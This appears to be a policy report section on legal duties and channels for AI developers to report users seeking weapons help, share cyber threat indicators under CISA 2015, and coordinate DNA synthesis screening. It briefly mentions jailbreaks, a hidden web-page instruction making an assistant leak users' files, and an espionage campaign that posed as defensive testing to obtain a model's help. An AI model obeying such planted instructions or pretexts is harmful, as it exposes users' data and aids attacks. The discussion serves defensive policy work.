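The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a private company that searches its own service for its own reasons, and the company may give the police what it finds. But if officials direct or strongly encourage the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The search would then usually need a warrant, and without one a judge could exclude the evidence from a trial.

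This affects what governments can safely tell developers. An agency can describe how a hostile group works, and the developer can improve its filters for everyone. If the agency names a suspect and asks the developer to read that person's conversations, it comes much closer to ordering a search. The same problem arises if a developer wants to ban a user and officials ask it to leave the account open so they can learn more.

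Human review also has a legal benefit. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched images to known abuse material, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open the images because he would learn more than Google had. Other courts have taken a different view of such matches. A developer whose staff read a conversation before reporting it avoids much of this dispute.

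### Child abuse material as a model

US law already requires online companies to report one kind of content, apparent child sexual abuse material. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a provider that learns of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. The law expressly does not require providers to look for the material, which is one reason courts have usually treated their searches as private rather than government searches. OpenAI says that its reports may include details of the user, the child and the content, and that NCMEC reviews them before sending them to the police.

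Supporters of a duty to report weapons queries can learn from this design, in which a company must report only material it knows about and a specialised body sorts the reports. OpenAI's volume of reports also shows that a developer can run such a system, although one user or image may lead to several reports.

Weapons queries are much harder to recognise than child sexual abuse images. The images are illegal to possess whatever the user intended, and software can match many of them to copies that investigators have already identified. A reviewer who sees one usually knows that a crime has occurred, but a question about a toxin is at most a reason to look further.

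### European and British rules

European law comes closer to a general duty. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information that users supply. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The danger need not be imminent, so the threshold for reporting is lower than OpenAI's.

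The article could cover some weapons work well before an attack. Under the EU's 2017 directive on combating terrorism, member states must treat research into chemical and biological weapons as a terrorist offence when the person has a terrorist aim. A developer that suspected such an aim might have to report a user who was still learning about these weapons. A technical question without any sign of intent would probably not require a report.

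Whether Article 18 covers a chatbot is unsettled. ChatGPT keeps users' conversations and uploaded files, which looks like hosting, but people use it mainly to generate new text, and the model's answers are not information that the user supplied. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, but many kinds of online service have to do so, so this doesn't prove that private conversations fall under Article 18. If they do, and if some of the hundreds of banned users were in the EU, OpenAI may have had to report any whom its reviewers suspected of planning a crime.

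EU data protection law allows a company to report a user to the authorities if it has a legal basis, such as a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life or a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's rights. The introductory text of the General Data Protection Regulation states that reporting a possible crime to the competent authority can be a legitimate interest. The company should send only what the authority needs, and it must meet separate rules if it sends the data outside the EU. Those rules would matter if OpenAI told the FBI about a user in France, as it did about the farmer in Brazil.

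Britain has a similar data protection law, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes disclosures easier to justify. A company that needs to share data to prevent a crime or respond to an emergency no longer has to weigh that purpose against the user's interests. Britain also has a reporting duty that isn't limited to online services. Section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime for a person to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information they know or believe might materially help to prevent an act of terrorism. This could in principle apply to a developer's staff in London who read a credible plan for an attack, though Parliament did not write it for people who review thousands of ambiguous conversations.

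### The argument for a duty to report

The argument for requiring developers to report weapons queries has four premises:

1. Some of the people who ask about weapons intend to make one.
2. The authorities can use a report in ways that the developer can't.
3. Developers will not report enough of these cases voluntarily.
4. The benefits of a duty outweigh the harm to legitimate users and the risk of driving dangerous ones elsewhere.

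One objection to referrals is that most users have no bad intentions, and a referral can do serious harm to an innocent person. The Brazilian farmer spent nearly two months in detention. His lawyer denies he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not see whether the model had encouraged him, or whether he was taking part in a fiction it had helped to write. OpenAI's policy lets users appeal against a ban but describes no similar remedy for someone the company has reported.

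A law could reduce this danger by requiring a human reviewer to find evidence of intent or preparation before the duty applies. It could also require the developer to send the relevant conversation in full, including the model's answers. Mistakes would still happen, but these conditions would make it easier for an investigator to notice one before anybody is arrested.

Authorities can check a user against information the developer lacks, such as purchases and known associates. Automated flags for rare crimes are mostly false, so the usual objection to reporting users is that authorities would receive too many reports. The July investigation suggests that this is less of a problem once staff have reviewed the flags. OpenAI banned hundreds of users worldwide over at least a summer, and in 2026 it made more than 200 referrals about violence in one quarter. Reporting all the banned users would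 have added to the authorities' work, but would hardly have overwhelmed them. The FBI also has specialists in weapons of mass destruction, who could assess such cases better than local police.

The number of reports could grow quickly if the law fined AI developers for every plot they missed. US banks must report suspicious transactions, and they file millions of reports a year, partly because they face penalties for missing a case and few consequences for reporting an innocent one. Developers would respond to such fines in the same way. Legislators could avoid this by penalising a company only if it concluded that a user was probably preparing a weapon and did not report it. But that rule would give companies a reason not to look, so it would need minimum standards for review. The more specific those standards were, the more the reviews might look like searches on the government's behalf.

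Some evidence suggests that companies report too little. OpenAI reported none of the users in the July investigation, and its employees had argued for more referrals in cases of violence. Companies also have reasons not to report users, since every referral reveals that their product attracted a dangerous user and may have helped one. However, OpenAI has since greatly increased its referrals without being legally required to. Pearl, The Decoder and CybersecAsia also do not connect any of the banned users with an attack, so OpenAI may have judged those users correctly.

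Whether a developer reports a user to the authorities now depends heavily on which company the person uses. Anthropic told the authorities about a grant application of uncertain purpose, while OpenAI did not tell them about people who had asked how to make biological weapons. The facts of the cases may explain some of that difference, but nobody outside the companies can tell, and a company could change its policy at any time. A legal standard would at least apply to every developer and give courts something to interpret.

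A duty to report might also discourage useful research. Scientists who work on vaccines or antidotes ask many of the questions that a reporting rule would target, and some would avoid AI tools if they feared a visit from the police. OpenAI's executives apparently wanted fewer refusals because they were worried about health researchers, and a report is much more intimidating than a refusal. A law could partly address this by exempting ordinary work within approved-access programmes. OpenAI already runs some in which vetted researchers and organisations face fewer automated restrictions, according to IBTimes UK. Students and independent researchers would have less protection, but a published rule that required evidence beyond the scientific question would probably worry them less than the current system, in which a company decides whether to report them by criteria that it describes only in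 general terms.

Finally, users could move to open-weight models that nobody monitors. Pearl suggests that in perhaps two years, people who know where to look might be able to get versions of today's leading models without safeguards. Careful attackers would leave first, so a duty to report would do little to catch them. It could still help catch careless attackers, who are more common than careful ones among the openly malicious users Anthropic has described.

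The objection that reporting drives users away applies equally to bans, which developers already use. If a company bans a user and tells nobody, no one can follow what the user does next. A confidential report made at the same time would at least give the authorities a name or a payment record before the user disappeared. Fear of driving users away is therefore a better argument for keeping reports confidential than for not making them.

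Together, these replies support a narrow duty to report when a trained reviewer has good reason to believe that someone is preparing a chemical or biological weapon, whether or not an attack is imminent. Developers would report to a specialist unit, and the law would protect those that reported in good faith. The replies do not support a duty to report everyone who asks how such weapons work. Even the narrow duty assumes that reviewers can recognise preparation from conversations often enough for the reports to be useful, which has not been tested.

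### Bills in Congress

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to tell the authorities about dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. The bill covers biological and chemical threats, but it mainly requires developers to report on models and events. If a company banned a user for asking several alarming questions, that would not obviously count as a safety incident.

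Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων*, a Greek account of the Journal's investigation, describes bipartisan proposals that go further and would require companies to report signs that users were seeking information about weapons of mass destruction. Taken literally, that standard would cover novelists and vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Replacing "seeking information" with "preparing to make" would exclude most of the novelists and researchers, but developers would have to make a harder judgement before each report.

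In a joint letter, leaders of the AI industry urged Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen orders for sequences that could help someone create a dangerous pathogen. An attempt to buy such a sequence is much stronger evidence of preparation than a question to a chatbot. Reports of these attempts would also help the authorities decide which reports about chatbot users deserved attention, if sellers and developers both reported to people who could compare the two.

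## Channels for cyber threats and software flaws

A developer that bans a hacker may also hold evidence that doesn't depend on the hacker's identity, such as a malware sample or an unfixed software flaw. It can share this evidence through channels that long predate chatbots. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies that share technical warnings, but it applies poorly to jailbreaks and doesn't cover questions about biology. The Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse that opened in July 2026, helps get software flaws fixed but doesn't deal with suspicious users.

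### Threat indicators

Attackers often use the same tools and web domains against many targets, so a warning from the first victim can protect the others. Suppose a bank discovers that a malicious program on its network is sending data to an unfamiliar domain. It gives the domain and a digital fingerprint of the program to the financial industry's Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). The ISAC alerts its other members, usually without naming the bank, and they block the domain and search their networks for the program. The bank or the ISAC can also tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks, and CISA can warn other industries.

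An ISAC can also spot trends that no single member would notice. The food and agriculture ISAC counted 167 ransomware incidents in its industry in 2023 and 295 in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness* (2026). Some of the increase may come from better reporting.

In the same article, MeriTalk reports that neither the US agriculture department nor the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave CISA the continuous threat information that Congress had required. Both blamed a lack of staff and money. Food companies had no dedicated way to report a cyber incident to the FDA.

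*What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA has lost nearly a third of its staff. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, says the agency now sends fewer alerts. An AI developer that gives CISA a useful indicator therefore can't assume the warning will reach everyone who needs it.

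### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

A warning about an attacker's domain can spread widely with little harm, but a warning about an unfixed flaw can show attackers where to strike. Security researchers therefore use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to write a fix. The details become public after the fix is available or a deadline has passed. Without a deadline, a maker could ignore the report indefinitely.

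When the finder of a flaw can't reach the maker, or the flaw affects products from dozens of companies, a coordinator can bring them together. In the United States, CISA shares this work with the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Both use the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where finders, makers and coordinators can discuss a flaw in private. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if the maker hasn't fixed it, but it can change the date in special cases.

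AI has strained this system. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that other software depends on, and many say that AI-generated bug reports have overwhelmed them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. It also cites a March finding by Mandiant, Google's investigations business, that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers had exploits.

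An AI developer may report a flaw or receive a report of one. Its model may find a flaw in someone else's browser, or an outsider may discover that a hidden instruction on a web page makes the developer's own assistant leak a user's files. Disclosure works less well for jailbreaks. A browser maker can usually correct the faulty line of code, whereas a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave many variations that still work. Publishing the details of the blocked jailbreak could then help attackers find those variations.

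### What CISA 2015 protects

CISA 2015 is a law that lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government. Sharing is voluntary. A defensive measure, such as a firewall rule that rejects traffic from a certain address, detects or blocks a threat. The law is separate from the agency with the same initials, which took its present form three years after the law was enacted.

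A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a way to defeat a security control or exploit a flaw, the flaw itself, the channel through which an attacker controls malware, the harm an incident caused, or any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat. The threat must involve an action that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm a computer system or the information on it. An action that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use doesn't count.

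Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists most of the legal protections that companies receive in return.

| A company's worry | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| A customer or another company will sue | Protection from liability for monitoring its own systems and for sharing indicators under the Act's rules |
| Exchanging information with a competitor will break antitrust law | An exemption for exchanges about cyber threats, though not for fixing prices or dividing up customers |
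| A journalist or rival will obtain the information from the government | An exemption from federal and state public-records laws |
| Sharing will give up a legal privilege or a trade secret | The company keeps both |
| A regulator will use the information against it | A ban on using shared indicators to regulate the company's lawful activities |

The last protection resembles what Hersman wants for AI threat data. But agencies may still use the information to inform general cybersecurity rules, respond to a specific threat of death or serious injury, and prosecute certain crimes.

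Before a company shares an indicator, it must look for personal information that isn't directly related to the threat and remove any that it knows is there. It can use software to do this. For example, a company may share the address that sent a phishing email, because it helps others recognise the attack, but it should remove the names of the employees who received the email. If an attacker used a stolen key, the developer should remove the key owner's details.

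A company that shares an indicator with the federal government generally gets the liability protection only if it uses the process run by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. Emailing an FBI contact can still qualify for some of the other protections. AI developers that rely on personal contacts in government may therefore have less legal protection than they expect.

The Act's most valuable phrase for a developer may be "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which allows a company to share an indicator even if another statute, such as the Stored Communications Act, would forbid it. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) calls this language critical to companies' confidence that sharing won't lead to expensive lawsuits. However, a developer can't use it to disclose a whole conversation unless all of it is necessary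 to describe the threat.

### How the definition applies to AI misuse

Congress wrote the definition before today's chatbots existed, and no court appears to have applied it to AI misuse. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel said he could make a good argument that it covers much of what AI requires, though he said it would benefit from an update. The answers below are interpretations of the text, and a developer's lawyers might disagree with some.

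| What the developer has | Is it a cyber threat indicator? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A malware sample from a banned account | Yes | It shows how an attack works |
| A transcript of someone developing an exploit | Partly | The technical details qualify, but much of the conversation may not |
| A jailbreak | Doubtful | The safeguard it defeats may not protect a computer system |
| A statement of what a model can do | Usually not | An ability is neither a threat nor a flaw |
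| A question about biology | No | The danger is not to a computer system |

A malware sample is the easiest information for an AI developer to share. It can reveal which flaw the attacker exploits and which server controls the infected machines. The developer doesn't need to identify the customer for other companies to block the malware, but it should still check the code for personal information, such as a victim's name or password.

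A transcript can include personal details unrelated to the attack. Suppose a user spends three hours with a model turning a firewall flaw into a working exploit, and also complains about a boss and mentions a child's illness. The flaw and the method of exploiting it are indicators, and perhaps so are the prompts that show how the user got the model to help, but the complaints and the illness are not. A developer would be safer sharing a technical summary with short extracts. To give the police the full conversation, it needs to rely on the rules for referrals.

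Jailbreaks are harder to classify as security vulnerabilities. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a legal definition under which a security vulnerability is any attribute of software, hardware or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A weakness in a model's filter may not qualify, because the same body of law defines a security control as something that protects a computer system or its information from unauthorised interference. A filter that blocks instructions for making a poison protects people, and the computer works normally even when the filter fails.

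Whether a jailbreak qualifies could depend on its purpose. One that makes an AI assistant hand over its owner's files probably qualifies, because it defeats a control on a computer system. There is also a good case for including the pretence of defensive testing in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, because it was part of an attack on real networks. The case is weak for a jailbreak that produces only advice about poisons, and a company might conclude that its user had merely broken the terms of service. The same technique can often do all of these things, so a developer that wants protection should describe the cyber use if it has evidence of one.

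If a developer reports that a model can take over a hardened network, defenders learn of a possible threat, but not of a specific attacker, method or flaw. If the developer also lists the flaws the model exploited, the list qualifies, but the general statement still may not. Developers that brief officials on capabilities usually need another legal basis, such as an agreement on early government access to models.

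A question about growing a virus, however alarming, falls outside the definition of an indicator. The government may use an indicator to respond to a threat from a weapon of mass destruction, but only after a company has shared something that qualifies as one. If someone hacks a laboratory to steal a pathogen's design, the evidence of the hacking qualifies, but a chatbot conversation about the pathogen doesn't.

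### Lapses and extensions

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years so that it could review the law before renewing it. The deadline fell during a budget dispute, and Congress has since extended the Act only for months at a time.

| Date | Event | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Congress passes the Act | 30 September 2025 |
| 1 October 2025 | The Act lapses as the government shuts down | |
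| 12 November 2025 | The law that reopens the government restores the Act | 30 January 2026 |
| 31 January 2026 | The Act lapses again for a few days | |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signs a retroactive extension | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Trump signs another temporary funding law that extends it | 11 December 2026 |

None of this reflects broad opposition to the Act. ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* reports the latest votes as 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, although those votes were on funding the whole government. The extensions also left the Act's substance unchanged, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes of the February law.

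The main obstacle to a long renewal has been Rand Paul, the Republican senator who chairs the committee responsible for the Act. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, and gives the example of the FBI visiting and threatening Twitter and Facebook. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the Act with CISA, an agency Paul criticises for trying to influence what platforms removed during the Biden administration.

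Paul's concern has little to do with the Act, under which companies share information about malware and software flaws. The Act gives officials no power to remove posts. Congress could address his concern in a separate law. Depending on its wording, his amendment might also affect what officials can say to AI developers about their models' answers, which is a reason to debate it separately.

The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the 2025 lapse appeared to have little effect on sharing, and Daniel hasn't seen much change either. Companies that already exchange information have contracts, habits and people they trust. The Act also still protects what they shared before it expired.

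A lawyer who approves an exchange in November can't promise that the same kind of exchange will be protected in January. Daniel thinks this uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that were considering whether to start sharing information. That is a greater concern for AI, since developers and their security partners are still building the relationships that banks have had for decades.

### The attempt at a ten-year renewal

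Section 1706 of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* reports that the House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. The section would also define AI and require the government to keep the ability to share indicators in real time, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) explains. Defining AI wouldn't by itself make a jailbreak a cyber threat indicator.

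The Senate never began debating its own version. In July, senators voted 50 to 46 to start debate, short of the 60 votes needed. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the war with Iran and the size of the military budget. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked the negotiators to keep section 1706 in the final bill.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress two days later, so Paul will lose his chairmanship in January. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat in line to replace him, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension. Michael Garcia, a former government cyber official, told Starks that Republican leaders might override Paul before then. Paul could still block bills from the minority, as he has before.

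At the beginning of December, the Act's future depended on an unrelated dispute in negotiations over temporary government funding. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify* describes limits on military action against Iran as the main obstacle to a funding law that would last into late March. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step that would let lawmakers combine temporary funding with the defence bill. The leaders had not yet published a text.

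A combined bill could renew the Act for a decade if the negotiators keep section 1706. A temporary funding law could extend the Act for a few more months, but only if lawmakers include an extension. If neither happens, the Act will lapse for the third time in fifteen months.

### Gold Eagle

The US government created Gold Eagle, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, because AI models find software flaws faster than people can sort and fix them. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, required the Treasury to set it up within 30 days. On 14 July, the White House announced that it was operating. The Treasury manages it with CISA and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon (The National Law Review, 2026). The order also gives roles to the National Cyber Director and the National Security Agency.

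The White House chose the Treasury partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos. Officials said the clearinghouse would use closed frontier models, including Mythos, to find flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The administration did not name the participating companies when the programme began, but Anthropic has said it will take part.

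A flaw passes through five stages on its way to a patch:

1. A researcher or company finds a flaw, often with an AI model, and reports it. People can sometimes do this anonymously.
2. Software checks whether the flaw is real, combines duplicate reports and helps to rank the flaws by urgency.
3. Selected reports go to CERT/CC, whose analysts contact the software's maker through VINCE.
4. The maker writes a patch, with help from the coordinators if it needs any.
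5. The coordinators publish the flaw and the patch, and the organisations that use the software install it.

Published accounts disagree about the first stage. Cybersecurity Dive's launch report calls VINCE the core of the programme and says anyone can use it to report a flaw to Gold Eagle. The National Law Review describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that sends only some reports on to VINCE. CISA's August guidance is closer to the second account. According to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the guidance describes Gold Eagle as software that processes AI-generated reports in bulk, and tells people with a traditional report to keep using VINCE.

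Participation is voluntary for private companies at every stage. AI developers don't have to scan software for flaws or report the ones they find, software makers don't have to write patches, and hospitals and water companies don't have to install them. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws, but those orders generally don't apply to anyone else.

Gold Eagle handles software flaws, not the people who exploit them. If Anthropic caught a criminal using Claude to exploit an unknown flaw in a company's firewall, it could report the flaw to Gold Eagle so that the firewall's maker could fix it. Its evidence about the criminal would have to go to the police or an intelligence agency, and a report of an attack in progress would go through the existing channels for incidents.

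### Experts' doubts about the clearinghouse

A month after the launch, security experts told Cybersecurity Dive that they doubted the clearinghouse could handle the work. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, said that CERT/CC lacked the money for enough analysts. Reports could then wait weeks or months. Automated sorting helps only until a person has to speak to the software's maker. If sorting removes 90% of 10,000 reports, analysts still have 1,000 to handle.

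Dan Lorenc, head of the security firm Chainguard, considered the emphasis on checking reports a little outdated because people now use AI models well enough to separate real flaws from invented ones. He also expected most people who find flaws to report them to the software's maker first. Chainguard runs Athena, a similar programme whose partners include Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, so Lorenc has an interest in how people see the government's version. The government also plans to stop people from scanning the same software twice, but Moussouris said it can coordinate only those who choose to participate.

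A store of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target for hackers. Moussouris asked why they would break into more than a thousand separate projects if they could find all the flaws in one place. Coordinators have always faced this risk, but it grows with the number of flaws they hold and the time each one waits for a fix. A shortage of analysts would therefore increase the risk as well as slow the service.

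Some experts questioned whether the Treasury should lead. Software makers have trusted CERT/CC for decades, and Congress made CISA responsible for coordination. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of Corridor, which secures AI-written code, wanted the government to restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead of creating a new programme. His criticism of the Treasury's leading role is persuasive, but Gold Eagle still relies on CERT/CC and VINCE for the work that depends most on trust.

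The clearinghouse could help most with choosing which flaws to fix first. A software maker may know how serious a flaw is but not know, as the government may, that a foreign intelligence service is attacking the water companies that use the product. Lorenc, despite his other doubts, called it "a really important role for the government" to tell people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Moussouris thought that checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if Gold Eagle did it well. She urged the government to start measuring results immediately, since otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped.

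The National Law Review noted that Gold Eagle also launched without guidance on how the government would protect the confidentiality of what companies submitted. Industry groups said in July that the program would be at risk without CISA 2015, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Wiley Rein suggests that contracts with participants could replace some of the law's protection. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so it couldn't stop an outsider from suing or override a public-records law.

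### Channels designed for AI

CISA published its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. JCDC is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's partnership with technology and security companies. The playbook lists what a company should include when it reports an incident or flaw involving an AI system, and describes how CISA can analyse the report and warn others. It creates no legal duty, and it refers companies to the protections in CISA 2015. It concentrates on attacks against AI systems, so it is less useful to a developer whose customer is writing malware than to one whose assistant has leaked customers' data.

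The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across industries such as energy and health care. More than a year later, there is no public sign that it has opened. Gold Eagle is not a full substitute, because an AI-ISAC could also share attackers' methods and warn members about jailbreaks. Its members would still need to know whether the law protected them when they shared a jailbreak.

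The government also lost a forum for more general discussions with companies that run critical infrastructure when the Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. Officials and companies had met through CIPAC for almost two decades, exempt from the usual rules on open meetings. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks the liability protection that companies had under CIPAC. In November 2026, Bennie Thompson, the Democrat likely to chair the House homeland security committee, was still promising to make sure that ANCHOR-CI was "eventually up and running".

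CISA 2015 can't fully replace that protection, because it covers indicators and defensive measures but not every conversation about risk. An AI developer could safely give a power company a malware sample, but the two would have less legal protection if they discussed with officials how the next generation of models might change attacks on the electricity grid.

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional auditors, supports the view that sharing falls short. Several of the experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. The report includes better sharing of threat information among its 16 policy options but doesn't recommend any particular one. The experts were discussing the difficulties defenders face when they use AI tools, so the finding is broader than misuse.

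GAO, the government's auditor, drew its examples of AI-assisted attacks from its analysis of industry reports, so it depended on what companies had chosen to publish. In one example, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into weakly protected devices.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no close equivalent of CISA 2015, but companies that share threat information with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have some legal cover. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, and section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give such an agency information that helps it do its job. The disclosure doesn't break a duty of confidence, though data protection law still applies. GCHQ is also outside Britain's freedom of information law. These protections don't apply when a company shares the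 same information with a competitor.

In the EU, the NIS2 Directive requires member states to let organisations voluntarily exchange information about threats, flaws and near misses. Each country must choose a national team to coordinate the disclosure of flaws, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a shared database of known flaws. The directive has no general exemption from liability or competition law like the American one. But a voluntary report to the authorities can't create new obligations for the organisation that makes it, which addresses the Frontier Model Forum's main worry about voluntary sharing.

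## Channels for biological and chemical threats

Anyone who wants to turn a chatbot's advice into a biological or chemical weapon needs materials, and the companies that sell them may notice a suspicious order. In the United States, a company that receives such an order for synthetic DNA can tell the FBI, but no general law requires it to. The EU and Britain require sellers of certain chemicals to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. No established channel links these sellers to AI developers, so a company may unknowingly sell DNA to someone a developer has banned for asking about weapons. Congress could create such a channel through a biological version of CISA 2015, the law on sharing cyber threat warnings, but none of the main biosecurity bills now before it appears to do so.

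### How a supplier handles a suspicious order

A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier as a text file, and the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. The same service could help someone obtain genetic material from a dangerous virus without going near a sample. Suppliers that screen their orders therefore work through four steps:

1. Software compares the order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
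2. Staff confirm who the customer is. If the software found a match, they also ask where the customer works and what the DNA is for.
3. The supplier fills the order or refuses it.
4. If the customer's answers leave serious doubts, the supplier contacts the FBI.

Most matches are innocent, because people developing vaccines and diagnostic tests also need such sequences, and harmless organisms share some genetic code with dangerous ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), a guide to the 2024 US rules, explains that a supplier could exempt a sequence of concern that posed no known risk.

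For the last step, US guidance directs suppliers to the weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. These agents get to know local laboratories, universities and companies so that people there know whom to call with a concern. A coordinator can check the customer against FBI records, consult specialists at headquarters and visit the customer, but the supplier may never learn the outcome.

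A supplier that refuses an order without telling the FBI may protect only itself, because the customer can try another company. AI developers face the same problem when they ban a user without telling anyone.

### The American rules

Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as voluntary guidance in 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the industry turned that guidance into its own standards. The government revised the guidance in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI then made screening a condition of federal research funding. A framework published in April 2024 required scientists with federal life-sciences grants to buy from suppliers that followed it, but the government relied mainly on the suppliers' own statements that they did.

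In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took a year and a half, during which the old timetable stayed in effect and suppliers were unsure what would replace it. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote in early October that the standard was about to start screening sequences by what they do instead of what they resemble, and that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. Software can check what a sequence resembles, but it may take a biologist to judge what an unfamiliar one does.

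The White House finally issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, called the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) It takes effect in stages until October 2027, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, explains in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
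|---|---|---|
| How the government knows a supplier complies | Mainly the supplier's own statement | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the screening system |
| Shortest order to screen | 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who reports | The supplier | The screening service reports flagged orders, and the supplier reports concerns it can't resolve |
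| Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory | Covered their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised |
| Penalty for a funded laboratory | Mainly its funding | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion |

Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). The records could matter as much as the reports, because if the FBI identifies a suspect in 2030, it will be able to find out what that person bought in 2028.

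If "flagged" comes to mean every match the software finds, most reports under the rule would concern ordinary scientists, just as most automated flags on chatbots concern harmless conversations. NIST has yet to standardise the procedures, and it could avoid this by having screeners report a match only after someone has looked at it.

The policy's largest gap is that it covers only people and organisations with federal research money. A company that sells to both funded and private customers may screen all of them, but doesn't have to. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, includes other reservations from several experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about buyers who divide an order among suppliers so that no supplier sees all of it. Gigi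 Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers new machines but not the many already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part.

The public list of suppliers tells honest scientists where to buy, but it also helps attackers work out which companies have no approval. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and it wants to prevent attackers from easily telling which suppliers might let an order through. A public list works against the second goal. The list is probably worth having, since funded scientists can't follow the policy without it, but it makes the unscreened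 part of the market more dangerous.

### International bodies, Britain and the EU

The main suppliers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members agree to a common screening protocol and reserve the right to refuse orders and notify the authorities. The protocol binds only companies that choose to join. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit, offers free screening software and works on international standards. The software lowers the cost of screening for small companies, but IBBIS has no law enforcement powers, so a supplier with a suspicious customer still has to contact its own government.

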